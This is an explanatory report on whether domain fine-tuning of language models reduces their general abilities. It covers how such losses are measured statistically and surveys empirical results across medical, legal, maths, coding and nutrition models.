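# The alignment tax of domain fine-tuning: does training a language model on a specialist task make it worse at others?

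## What domain fine-tuning is and what "alignment tax" means here

Domain fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on examples from one specialist field, such as law or protein biology. Companies and researchers do it because general models are often weak in such fields, and it usually raises their scores there. The concern is that it may also make them worse at other tasks. After training on legal questions, for example, a model may be worse at arithmetic or at keeping to a word limit, although the legal data had nothing to do with either. Some researchers call this loss an alignment tax, a term taken from a different debate.

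### From pretraining to domain SFT

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, by training it to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model can do many things, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model, was asked to turn a zucchini recipe into a shopping list and responded with the next step of the recipe, a baking time.

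Instruction tuning deals with this. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, collected example answers to some 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining. A little over a thousandth of the original computing was therefore enough to change the model's behaviour broadly, which means that a small amount of fine-tuning can also change behaviour that a developer wants to keep.

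Domain SFT is the same procedure with narrower data. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now usually apply it to a model that has already been instruction-tuned. The data can be very narrow. For example, one of the paper's datasets holds 500,000 biology examples full of DNA, RNA and protein sequences, and another asks for a velocity profile of the ground from measurements of seismic surface waves. The base model is the model just before this training. It may be an instruction-tuned assistant or a model with pretraining only, which affects what it had to lose.

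### What one training step does

For a prompt $x$ and a target answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to a token after the prompt and the correct earlier part of the answer. The loss reaches zero only if every target token has probability 1. An equally good answer in other words earns no credit, and no term in the sum refers to any other task.

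Suppose the prompt is "What is consideration in contract law?" and the target is the two tokens "Something exchanged". The model gives "Something" a probability of 0.5 and then "exchanged" a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The remaining probability at the second position is split between "thoughtful" (0.5) and "kind" (0.3), which fit the everyday sense of "consideration".

The model computes these probabilities by applying the softmax function to raw scores, one for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, or the probability minus 1 if the token is the target. A training step that reduces the loss therefore raises the score of "exchanged" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the scores of "thoughtful" and "kind" in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the three probabilities would become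 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, and the second token's part of the loss would fall from 1.61 to 0.78.

But training cannot move the scores directly. It moves the weights, and the same weights produce the scores for every other prompt, including "How can I show my neighbour some consideration?", where "thoughtful" was a perfectly good word. Ren and Sutherland worked out in 2024 how far a step on one prompt shifts the answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, gives the result for a single token. Leaving out a small remainder, it is

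$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt in the training data, $x'$ is the other prompt, $\pi$ is the model's probability and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. $G$ holds the slopes from the example above. $K$ measures how much the scores for the two prompts depend on the same weights, and $A$ converts a change in scores into a change in log-probabilities. If $K$ is close to zero, the step barely changes the model's probabilities for $x'$. If $K$ is large, the step changes them too, which helps when the two prompts call for similar answers and hurts when they do not.

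The formula holds for one small step and one token. Whole answers are more complicated because each token depends on those before it, but small effects may well add up. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) applies the same formula to the loss of earlier knowledge. It relies on another finding by Ren and Sutherland, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, thousands of steps on similar legal prompts would tend to push an unrelated answer the same way instead of cancelling out.

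### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is much older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but gradually.

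French attributes this forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise to inputs it hasn't seen. The first round of training finds weights that work for the old sums. The second changes them to work for the new sums, and nothing in it requires them to keep working for the old ones. The forgetting is so abrupt because even small changes to the weights can destroy what the network had learned.

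Two other results in French's review are mildly encouraging for language models. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks which seemed to have lost everything could often relearn it very quickly, so a network that scores zero may still retain the knowledge, though later work found cases where it had not. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a domain with plenty of internal regularity. Pretraining on web text looks like a very large version of this, which is a reason to expect milder losses from domain SFT than from the addition sums. However, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) argues that deep networks still almost completely lack people's ability to learn one thing after another. We can't tell from theory how much a large pretrained model will lose.

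### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, a popular fine-tuning method that Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains far fewer numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$ (not the $A$ of the earlier formula). A layer with input $a$ then computes $(W_0 + BA)a$ instead of $W_0a$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses thin matrices of rank 8, which gives a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues report that the method can reduce the trainable numbers for GPT-3 as a whole by a factor of 10,000.

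LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so removing $BA$ restores the base model. While $BA$ is in place, it acts on every prompt, whether or not the prompt concerns law. LoRA limits the kind of change training can make to the model, but this alone does not protect performance on other tasks.

### Where the term comes from

"Alignment tax" began as a term in AI safety, where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people want of it. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The tax was whatever developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page includes developers' time, computing power and performance. The concern was that if the aligned system is more expensive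 or less capable, somebody will be tempted to deploy the unaligned one.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the performance part of the alignment tax. In their main comparison, they kept the training the same and ran the models on standard tests with and without a long prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On Python coding problems, where the models had already been fine-tuned on Python code, the prompt made small models worse and the two largest better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more.

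The sense of "alignment tax" closest to the one in this report comes from Ouyang and colleagues. After SFT, they trained GPT-3 further with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to give answers that scored higher on a separate reward model fitted to contractors' rankings of answers. The contractors much preferred the resulting models to GPT-3, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. The table gives their scores for the largest model, with a few worked examples in the prompt where the test allows them.

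| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, everyday inference (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

PPO caused most of the decline in scores, but the SFT column is the most relevant to domain fine-tuning. Imitating example answers lowered scores by roughly 4 to 5 points on three of the four tests, even though the examples covered a wide range of tasks. It also improved other results, including the score on QuAC (question answering in conversation), which rose from 45.38 to 48.77.

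The last column shows the remedy. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, so that training maximised

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, E_{\text{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model's answers, and the third rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the plain PPO in the table. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance and hardly changed the contractors' preferences. Increasing the drift penalty did not work as well. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with pretrained GPT as the reference, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 100 times its default, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not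 recover. The penalty only compares answers to customers' prompts, which may be why it helped so little on other kinds of tests.

Jan Leike, who co-led that work, later defined the performance tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as the drop in performance on some capability between the unaligned model and the aligned one. The tax is negative when alignment training improves a score. Leike would prefer to express it as the extra computing needed to make up for the loss. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its earlier performance has a tax of 100%.

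Papers continued to use "alignment tax" for the side effects of training on human preferences. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it for losses on other language tasks, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses it for damage to multi-turn conversations. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues applied the term to the general ability a model loses in domain SFT. They attribute this loss to catastrophic forgetting and propose keeping domain knowledge in a separate memory module. Many authors call the loss itself "forgetting" and never mention a tax.

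The newer use of "alignment tax" is loose, because domain SFT need not aim at alignment. Training a model to infer ground velocities from seismic curves, for example, does not make it more honest or helpful. Alignment can even be part of what is lost, since the base model is normally an assistant that learned to follow instructions through alignment training, and domain SFT can weaken that habit. Researchers calculate the tax the same way in both uses, by comparing a model's scores before and after training.

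### The question in testable form

The size of the tax is easy to get wrong because it depends on which earlier model is the baseline. In Ouyang and colleagues' results on SQuADv2, the PPO model scores 18 points below GPT-3 but 14 points below the SFT model. The prompts matter at least as much. On DROP, the SFT model does slightly better than GPT-3 when the prompt includes worked examples, which suggests that SFT caused no loss. Without the examples, GPT-3 scores 27.53 and the SFT model 15.79, a drop of more than two fifths.

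A fair test therefore compares a base model with the same model after domain SFT on a general suite, a fixed set of tests on tasks outside the domain, using the same prompts and scoring. The alignment tax is the base model's score minus the fine-tuned model's score, in percentage points. On tests with right and wrong answers, this equals forgetting minus backward transfer. Forgetting is the share of questions that the base model answers correctly and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Backward transfer is the share that the base model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model answers correctly. The question is whether forgetting exceeds backward transfer after domain SFT, and by how much.

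## Measuring the loss and telling a small one from noise

The change in average score after fine-tuning is what matters to someone who will ask a model a broad mix of questions. But by itself it doesn't show how many answers changed, or whether a drop of a point or two would recur on different questions.

### What the average hides

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare the two models question by question. Let $a_i^{pre}$ be 1 if the base model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not, and let $a_i^{post}$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. On $N$ questions, forgetting and backward transfer are

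$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i^{pre}\,(1 - a_i^{post}), \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - a_i^{pre})\,a_i^{post}$$

and the drop in the average score is $F - BT$. A model that loses 10% of the questions and gains 9% has a tax of one point, and so does a model that loses 1% and gains nothing. Harmon and colleagues argue that pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable: learning about one US president does not make up for forgetting another. This matters most to people who rely on the model for one particular kind of question.

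Large losses and gains often cancel, at least in the neighbouring field of model compression. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 12%, while the median change in the average score was only 2.2 points. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers still changed between right and wrong in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model failed 34 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had failed.

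A score can also flip without any damage to the model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 questions with the same command and no random sampling, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or the serving software flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order in which a computer adds up numbers. When the same model chose its words with a little randomness on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test, about 20% of the scores flipped each time.

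These flips happened without any training, so a model compared with itself will seem to have forgotten something. Researchers can measure this noise floor by running the base model twice and counting the flips. Apparent forgetting after domain SFT is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this floor.

### Correcting for guesses

Guessing can also look like forgetting on multiple-choice tests. If two models guess at random among four options, each will score about 25%, and the second will get wrong 75% of the questions that the first got right. As a result, 18.75% of all the questions will count as forgotten, although neither model knew any of the answers.

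Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then one lucky one, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ gets a share $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all the questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from luck alone is

$$F_{chance} = \frac{1-\bar a^{pre}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{post})$$

They subtract this from $F$ and replace any negative result with zero. For the two guessing models, the correction removes the whole 18.75%.

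Suppose that accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and the model gets no question right that it previously got wrong. Raw forgetting is then 10 points. The lucky share before training is 20/3, or 6.7%, and 30% of that is 2 points, so corrected forgetting is 8 points. Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, including in the 2026 conference version, but that figure does not follow from their formula.

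Luck is expected to produce as much backward transfer as forgetting, so the correction normally cancels out of the tax and affects only forgetting and backward transfer taken separately. It is probably too small for those two measures, because multiplying by the error rate on all questions treats a lucky guess as no more likely to go wrong later than any other correct answer. In practice, the fine-tuned model often has to guess on the same questions as the base model, and with four options a guess is wrong 75% of the time. If training changes nothing and a model with 80% accuracy guesses again on the questions it guessed on before, 5% of all questions go from right to wrong. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so the corrected figure still shows 3.7 points of forgetting when there was none.

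Harmon and colleagues also tried a measure that does not use the formula and counts only questions on which two runs with different random seeds agree, both before and after training. The two measures were highly correlated and showed the same overall trends. I would therefore trust the corrected figures more for comparing models than as absolute amounts.

The same assumption about guessing puts a ceiling on forgetting, because a model cannot forget what it never knew:

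$$F_{max} = \frac{k\,\bar a^{pre} - 1}{k-1}$$

On a test with four options per question, a base model that scores 80% can forget at most 73% of the questions, and one that scores 30% can forget at most 7%. A small loss on a very hard test may therefore just mean that the model had little to lose. Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting was far below the maximum in the models they studied, but forgetting in a weak base model could easily come close to it.

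### A paired test

Suppose a general suite has 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model right | 755 | 45 | 800 |
| Base model wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The tax is 1.5 points. To see how uncertain this is, treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The change on each question is −1, 0 or +1, and its variance is

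$$F + BT - (F-BT)^2 = 0.045 + 0.030 - 0.015^2 \approx 0.0748$$

The standard error of the average change is $\sqrt{0.0748/1000}$, or 0.86 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of −1.5, from about −3.2 to +0.2 points.

A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. The variances of the two scores then add up:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000} + \frac{0.785 \times 0.215}{1000}} \approx 0.0181$$

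That is 1.81 points, and the interval becomes −5.1 to +2.1, about twice as wide. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from whether the sample happens to contain easy or hard questions. This affects both models alike, so pairing the comparison removes most of it. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing typically overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2 for compressed models.

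The statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1947 that such a test depends only on the questions where the two results differ, in this case the 75 whose results changed after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of at least 45 losses in 75 changes would then be about 5.3%, slightly above the conventional 5% threshold, so the result narrowly misses significance.

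Kübler and colleagues recommend this exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test. The test clearly detected a drop of 0.79 points in an 8-billion-parameter model with about 25,000 questions, and a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter model with about 20,000. Losses this small can be measured, but only with far more questions than many evaluations use.

A general suite usually contains several tests, and someone who checks 20 of them separately at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. One solution from Kübler and colleagues is to pool all the flips, which works best when a loss is spread across the suite. Another is to compare the most striking drop on any test with the most striking drop chance alone would produce across 20 tests, which is better at finding a loss confined to one ability. Domain SFT could plausibly cause either pattern, so it makes sense to use both methods.

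### Why "no significant drop" does not show "no drop"

In the example above, a researcher could truthfully report that the two-sided test found no significant difference. But the interval includes a drop of 3.2 points, which many users would care about. With only 100 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from −6.9 to +3.9. Using fewer questions makes it easier to find no significant drop.

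Many published evaluations are too small to tell a small loss from noise. Among 1,398 comparisons involving older compressed models, Singh found a significant difference in 27% and could show that the scores were within 2 points of each other in 5%. In most of the rest, the evaluation was too small to show either.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule that out. The standard procedure is TOST (two one-sided tests). The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the smallest change that would matter, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true change is $-m$ or lower and that it is $+m$ or higher. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the change lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between $-m$ and $+m$. A researcher who only needs to rule out a loss of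 $m$ or more can run the lower test alone.

For the 1,000 questions, the 90% interval runs from −2.9 to −0.1. It narrowly excludes zero because it uses a normal approximation, while the exact coin-toss calculation just misses significance. The models are equivalent within 3 points but not within 2. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results and should give a reason for it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, partly because this is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.

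A difference can be both statistically significant and within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points. Four of the models tested did significantly better in one language than in the other, by up to 4.8 points, and all four still passed the equivalence test. A 10-point margin is too wide for a user who would mind losing four points.

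Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes a lot of questions. If the true change is zero and a share $p$ of the questions flips, the number needed for an 80% chance of success is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p}{m^2}$$

If 7.5% of questions flip, as in the example, this gives about 1,600 questions for a margin of 2 points and 6,400 for a margin of 1 point. Singh uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, but that gives only a 60% chance of success when the true change is zero, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. The numbers of required questions in Singh's tables are therefore about 28% too low.

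Singh is still right that the number of questions needed depends on how many answers flip, and not directly on how hard the test is. Compressing a model typically flipped 14% of answers on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, but under 5% on the harder science test GPQA. MMLU therefore needs about three times as many questions for the same margin. If domain SFT flips more answers than compression does, testing it will take even more questions.

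### An equivalence test with eight training runs

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied this approach to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other. Yuan took Qwen3.5-4B, a small model already trained with SFT on questions about company filings, and trained it further using LoRA and DPO, a preference method. The baseline was the model after SFT, so the results measure the loss from preference training, not from domain SFT. All three test tasks also came from the same financial domain. But the design would work just as well for domain SFT.

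Each task had 160 questions. In the extraction task, the model had to find a company's ticker, a section and a date in a passage. In the tool-call task, it had to write a correctly structured request to software, and in the routing task, it had to assign a query to one of five categories. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and chose a 5-point margin in advance. A task passed only if its 90% interval was within the margin both across training runs and across questions, and at least seven of the eight runs were individually within 5 points.

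| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change | 90% interval across runs | 90% interval across questions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

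The tool-call result shows why both intervals are useful. The eight runs agreed fairly closely, but 28 of the 45 losses fell on five questions, so another set of 160 questions might have given a noticeably different figure. The extraction result is less reassuring than "equivalent" sounds. Only four of the eight runs were within 2 points of the baseline, so the result would have failed with a margin that small. Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the seeds before fixing the plan, but the three verdicts are the same using only the other six.

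Repeating the training mattered most for routing, where one run lost 17 points and another lost 45 from the same starting model and data. A researcher with a single run could have reported either figure. Harmon and colleagues also used at least three seeds, but they used them to repeat the evaluation of models that other people had already trained. This averages out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

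Variation between runs can also make a small difference inconclusive. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares full LoRA with a less resource-intensive version over eight pairs of runs. The average difference on the Spider benchmark was 0.30 points, but the runs varied so much that the test could not show equivalence within 2 points.

A paired test also requires results for each question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 problems but based its equivalence test on three run averages, because the researchers had not linked each problem's results across conditions. Saving and matching these results takes very little effort.

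### Prompt format and answer extraction

More questions and more seeds do not help if the scoring is biased against one of the models. Harmon and colleagues encountered this problem with models given extra pretraining on code. With a chat-style prompt and no examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but many of their answers were surrounded by code. A model asked about a US president might answer and then go on to write a program. When the prompt included a few worked examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

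For this reason, Harmon and colleagues give worked examples to models that have only been pretrained and plain instructions to instruction-tuned models. This departs from the rule that both models should get the same prompt, which works well in the usual case of domain SFT, where both models are instruction-tuned. When the base model has only been pretrained, there may be no single prompt that suits both, and the safest course is to report results with and without examples.

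The next step, finding the answer in the model's output, can go wrong too. Scoring programs often look for a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B". Harmon and colleagues found coding models that put the correct answer in a variable and printed it, and others that gave an option's numerical value instead of its letter. They had another language model extract the answers, which made the outliers less extreme and left the overall trends unchanged. The extracting model also saw the correct answer, which may have made it lenient.

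Errors in extracting a model's answers can change its score by much more than the losses researchers are trying to measure. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and one model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. In Yuan's study, accuracy on the extraction task seemed to have fallen to 61.6% partway through training, but it was 98.8% once the scorer accepted "1" as well as "Item 1". An extraction error can also hide a loss. Kübler and colleagues had to drop a maths test for their 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing problem put even the original model's score close to zero.

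Whether a format error counts as a real loss depends on how the model is used. If another program reads the output, "1" instead of "Item 1" may well break that program, and a model that stops following format instructions has become less useful. But the model still has the underlying knowledge, and correcting its format may be much easier than restoring lost knowledge. I think researchers should score answers both strictly and leniently and report both scores.

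Yuan's scorer similarly separates invalid labels from wrong ones. At the end of training, 10.6% of the routing outputs were not valid labels and 25.8% were valid but wrong, so formatting accounts for only part of that loss. *CapTrack* (2026) also makes this distinction in its test suite, which measures competence, default behaviour and compliance with protocols separately.

### Choosing a checkpoint

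Developers usually save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the best one. If they choose it using the same questions they use to measure the loss, the loss will look too small. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and the score of each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The highest-scoring one will score about 1 point too high on average, which would hide most of a 1.5-point tax.

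Yuan's scores for each checkpoint show how much the choice of checkpoint could matter. The average change on extraction was −0.55 points at the final step, but picking the best of the five saved checkpoints in each run would have turned it into a gain of 2.0 points. On routing, the same choice would have cut the loss from 30.2 points to 8.6, but mostly for a different reason. The earliest checkpoint, saved after only 20 of the 180 training steps, was the best in all eight runs.

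Stopping early to protect general ability can be sensible, as long as the reported domain score comes from the checkpoint where training stopped. Yuan avoided the selection problem by deciding in advance to use the final step. Developers can also choose a checkpoint using one set of questions and measure the tax on another.

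## How large the losses are and which abilities they hit

Measured losses from domain fine-tuning range from nothing to almost 90 points. They vary mainly because researchers test different abilities. They also depend on how narrow the training data are and how much the training changes the model.

### A few points in medicine

Several recent studies of medical models found modest losses. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on medical data lowered the average score on three general tests from 86.1 to 81.3. The tests were MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit) and CLUEWSC (a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to). All three scores could have fallen by about 5 points, or just one by about 14.

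The medical models in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) also did worse on general tests than the models they started from. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3 27B, did too, so the problem is not limited to academic projects with small budgets.

The German clinical models in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) are an exception. They kept their scores on German versions of general tests, and several rose slightly. But their training included further pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so the results don't isolate the effect of SFT. The tests also covered only knowledge, science questions, everyday inference and school maths, so the models could still have become worse at following instructions.

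### What a wider set of tests picks up

*CapTrack* covers many more abilities. Researchers at several German institutes and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters fine-tuned seven instruction-tuned models on legal or medical data. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 4 billion to 80 billion parameters. Each SFT dataset had 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. They trained each model for one pass through the data, at a low learning rate of one millionth.

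The researchers then ran 28 benchmarks, which they sorted into three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do when prompted well, including recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages. "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as how readily it answers and how long its answers are. "HOW" covers how reliably it carries out a request that involves a set format, a software tool, a citation or several turns of conversation.

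*CapTrack* gives each change as a percentage of the base model's score, not in points. A fall of less than 1% counts as none, 1% to 5% as minor, 5% to 10% as moderate, 10% to 20% as major and anything larger as catastrophic. A six-point drop is therefore moderate for a model that started at 90 and catastrophic for one that started at 25. The table shows some of the average percentage changes after SFT on the legal data.

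| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, maths and coding | −4.3 | −11.3 | stable |
| Following explicit instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Share of the expected content covered | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

Among the "CAN" abilities, performance in other languages fell most, by up to 29.4% for Llama, though it hardly changed for Gemma. The ability to keep track of earlier instructions in a conversation fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. The ability to cite the right source fell by 4.6% to 8.2% across the model families. The abilities to understand a supplied passage and handle very long documents changed little.

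SFT did much more damage than preference training. When the researchers matched the amount of data, the domain mix and the learning rate, SFT lowered the measures by up to 12.7% on average and DPO by less than 3%. Running DPO after SFT shrank Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%, which suggests SFT had not erased the ability.

A short test suite can miss losses like these. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, or at most four questions on each test. A developer who ran only those two would have concluded that nothing had changed. But the model's multilingual robustness, which *CapTrack* measures with maths problems and reading questions in other languages, fell by 16.4%. Even on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, its score moved by less than 1% under every training method, whereas Llama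 3.1 8B gained 9.6% from legal SFT.

Some changes in the "WILL" group are not losses. Many lawyers would welcome shorter answers with fewer emojis. The largest fall, 54.9% for Gemma, comes from a test in which the researchers cut off the end of a long prompt, including the question, and counted how often the model still attempted a response. It may well be sensible for a model not to attempt one when the question is missing.

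The medical models show clearer signs of damage, and within their own field. After SFT, all seven were better at classifying cause and effect in biomedical text. But when a judge model compared their free-form medical advice with that of their base models, the fine-tuned models won only 9% to 42% of the comparisons. The medical data included flashcards and classification exercises, which may have taught the models to answer too briefly, and the judge may also have been biased toward longer answers.

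### Losses of tens of points

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which compared 19 fine-tuned models with their instruction-tuned base models. Sixteen of the fine-tuned models were popular public ones, eight for maths and eight for coding. The team trained the other three to estimate the carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy in a meal from a description. The table gives average scores in per cent.

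| Models | Ability tested | Base | Fine-tuned | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | Obeying instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 52.7 | −18.6 |
| Maths | Obeying instructions while solving a problem | 50.1 | 21.3 | −28.8 |
| Maths | Labelling the answer in the question's language | 90.6 | 50.2 | −40.4 |
| Coding | Obeying instructions (IFEval) | 75.0 | 45.1 | −29.9 |
| Coding | Writing exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 | −12.4 |
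| Coding | Reading comprehension, English | 86.1 | 62.5 | −23.6 |
| Coding | Reading comprehension, French | 81.0 | 66.2 | −14.8 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 | −33.7 |
| Coding | Yes-or-no questions about planning | 77.0 | 65.9 | −11.1 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 | −75.4 |
| Nutrition | Recognising that a query is not about food | 98.8 | 22.6 | −76.2 |

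The unweighted average loss across the 11 rows is 33.2 points, but the two nutrition rows account for over 40% of the total. Without them, the average is 23.7 points, still several times the loss in the medical studies. The gains were large too. The maths models' average score on AIME 2024, a difficult competition, rose from 11.3% to 56.0%.

One maths example illustrates the loss. Both models were asked to find the remainder of a polynomial division and to answer entirely in lowercase letters. The base model followed the lowercase rule but made an arithmetic mistake. The fine-tuned model found the right remainder but used capital letters, including an R for the remainder.

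The most extreme case is a nutrition model built on Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning, it acknowledged that a query had nothing to do with food only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%. A model with this training responds to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate. The prompt contains instructions to point out irrelevant input and to reply in the user's language, and it also contained them during training. But all 40,000 training examples were meal descriptions in English, so the model could ignore both instructions without increasing its loss.

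Tang and colleagues scored both nutrition abilities crudely, by searching each response for phrases such as "contributes about". They took these phrases as a sign that the reply was in English or contained an invented estimate. A base model that invented an estimate with different wording would have passed, so the base models' scores may be somewhat too high, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 75 points.

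### The same models on different tests

Harmon and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion about models of the same kind. They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and described the forgetting as low to moderate in most cases. The table shows selected results in percentage points, corrected for guessing. The tax figures are approximate.

| Model | Specialism | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Tax |
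| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMO, 32B | Reasoning, little data | 2.6 | 6.2 | −3.6 |
| OpenThinker2, 32B | Reasoning, mixed domains | 2.9 | 5.3 | −2.4 |
| s1.1, 32B | Reasoning, little data | 3.9 | 6.2 | −2.3 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | Reasoning, mixed domains | 8.4 | 9.7 | −1.3 |
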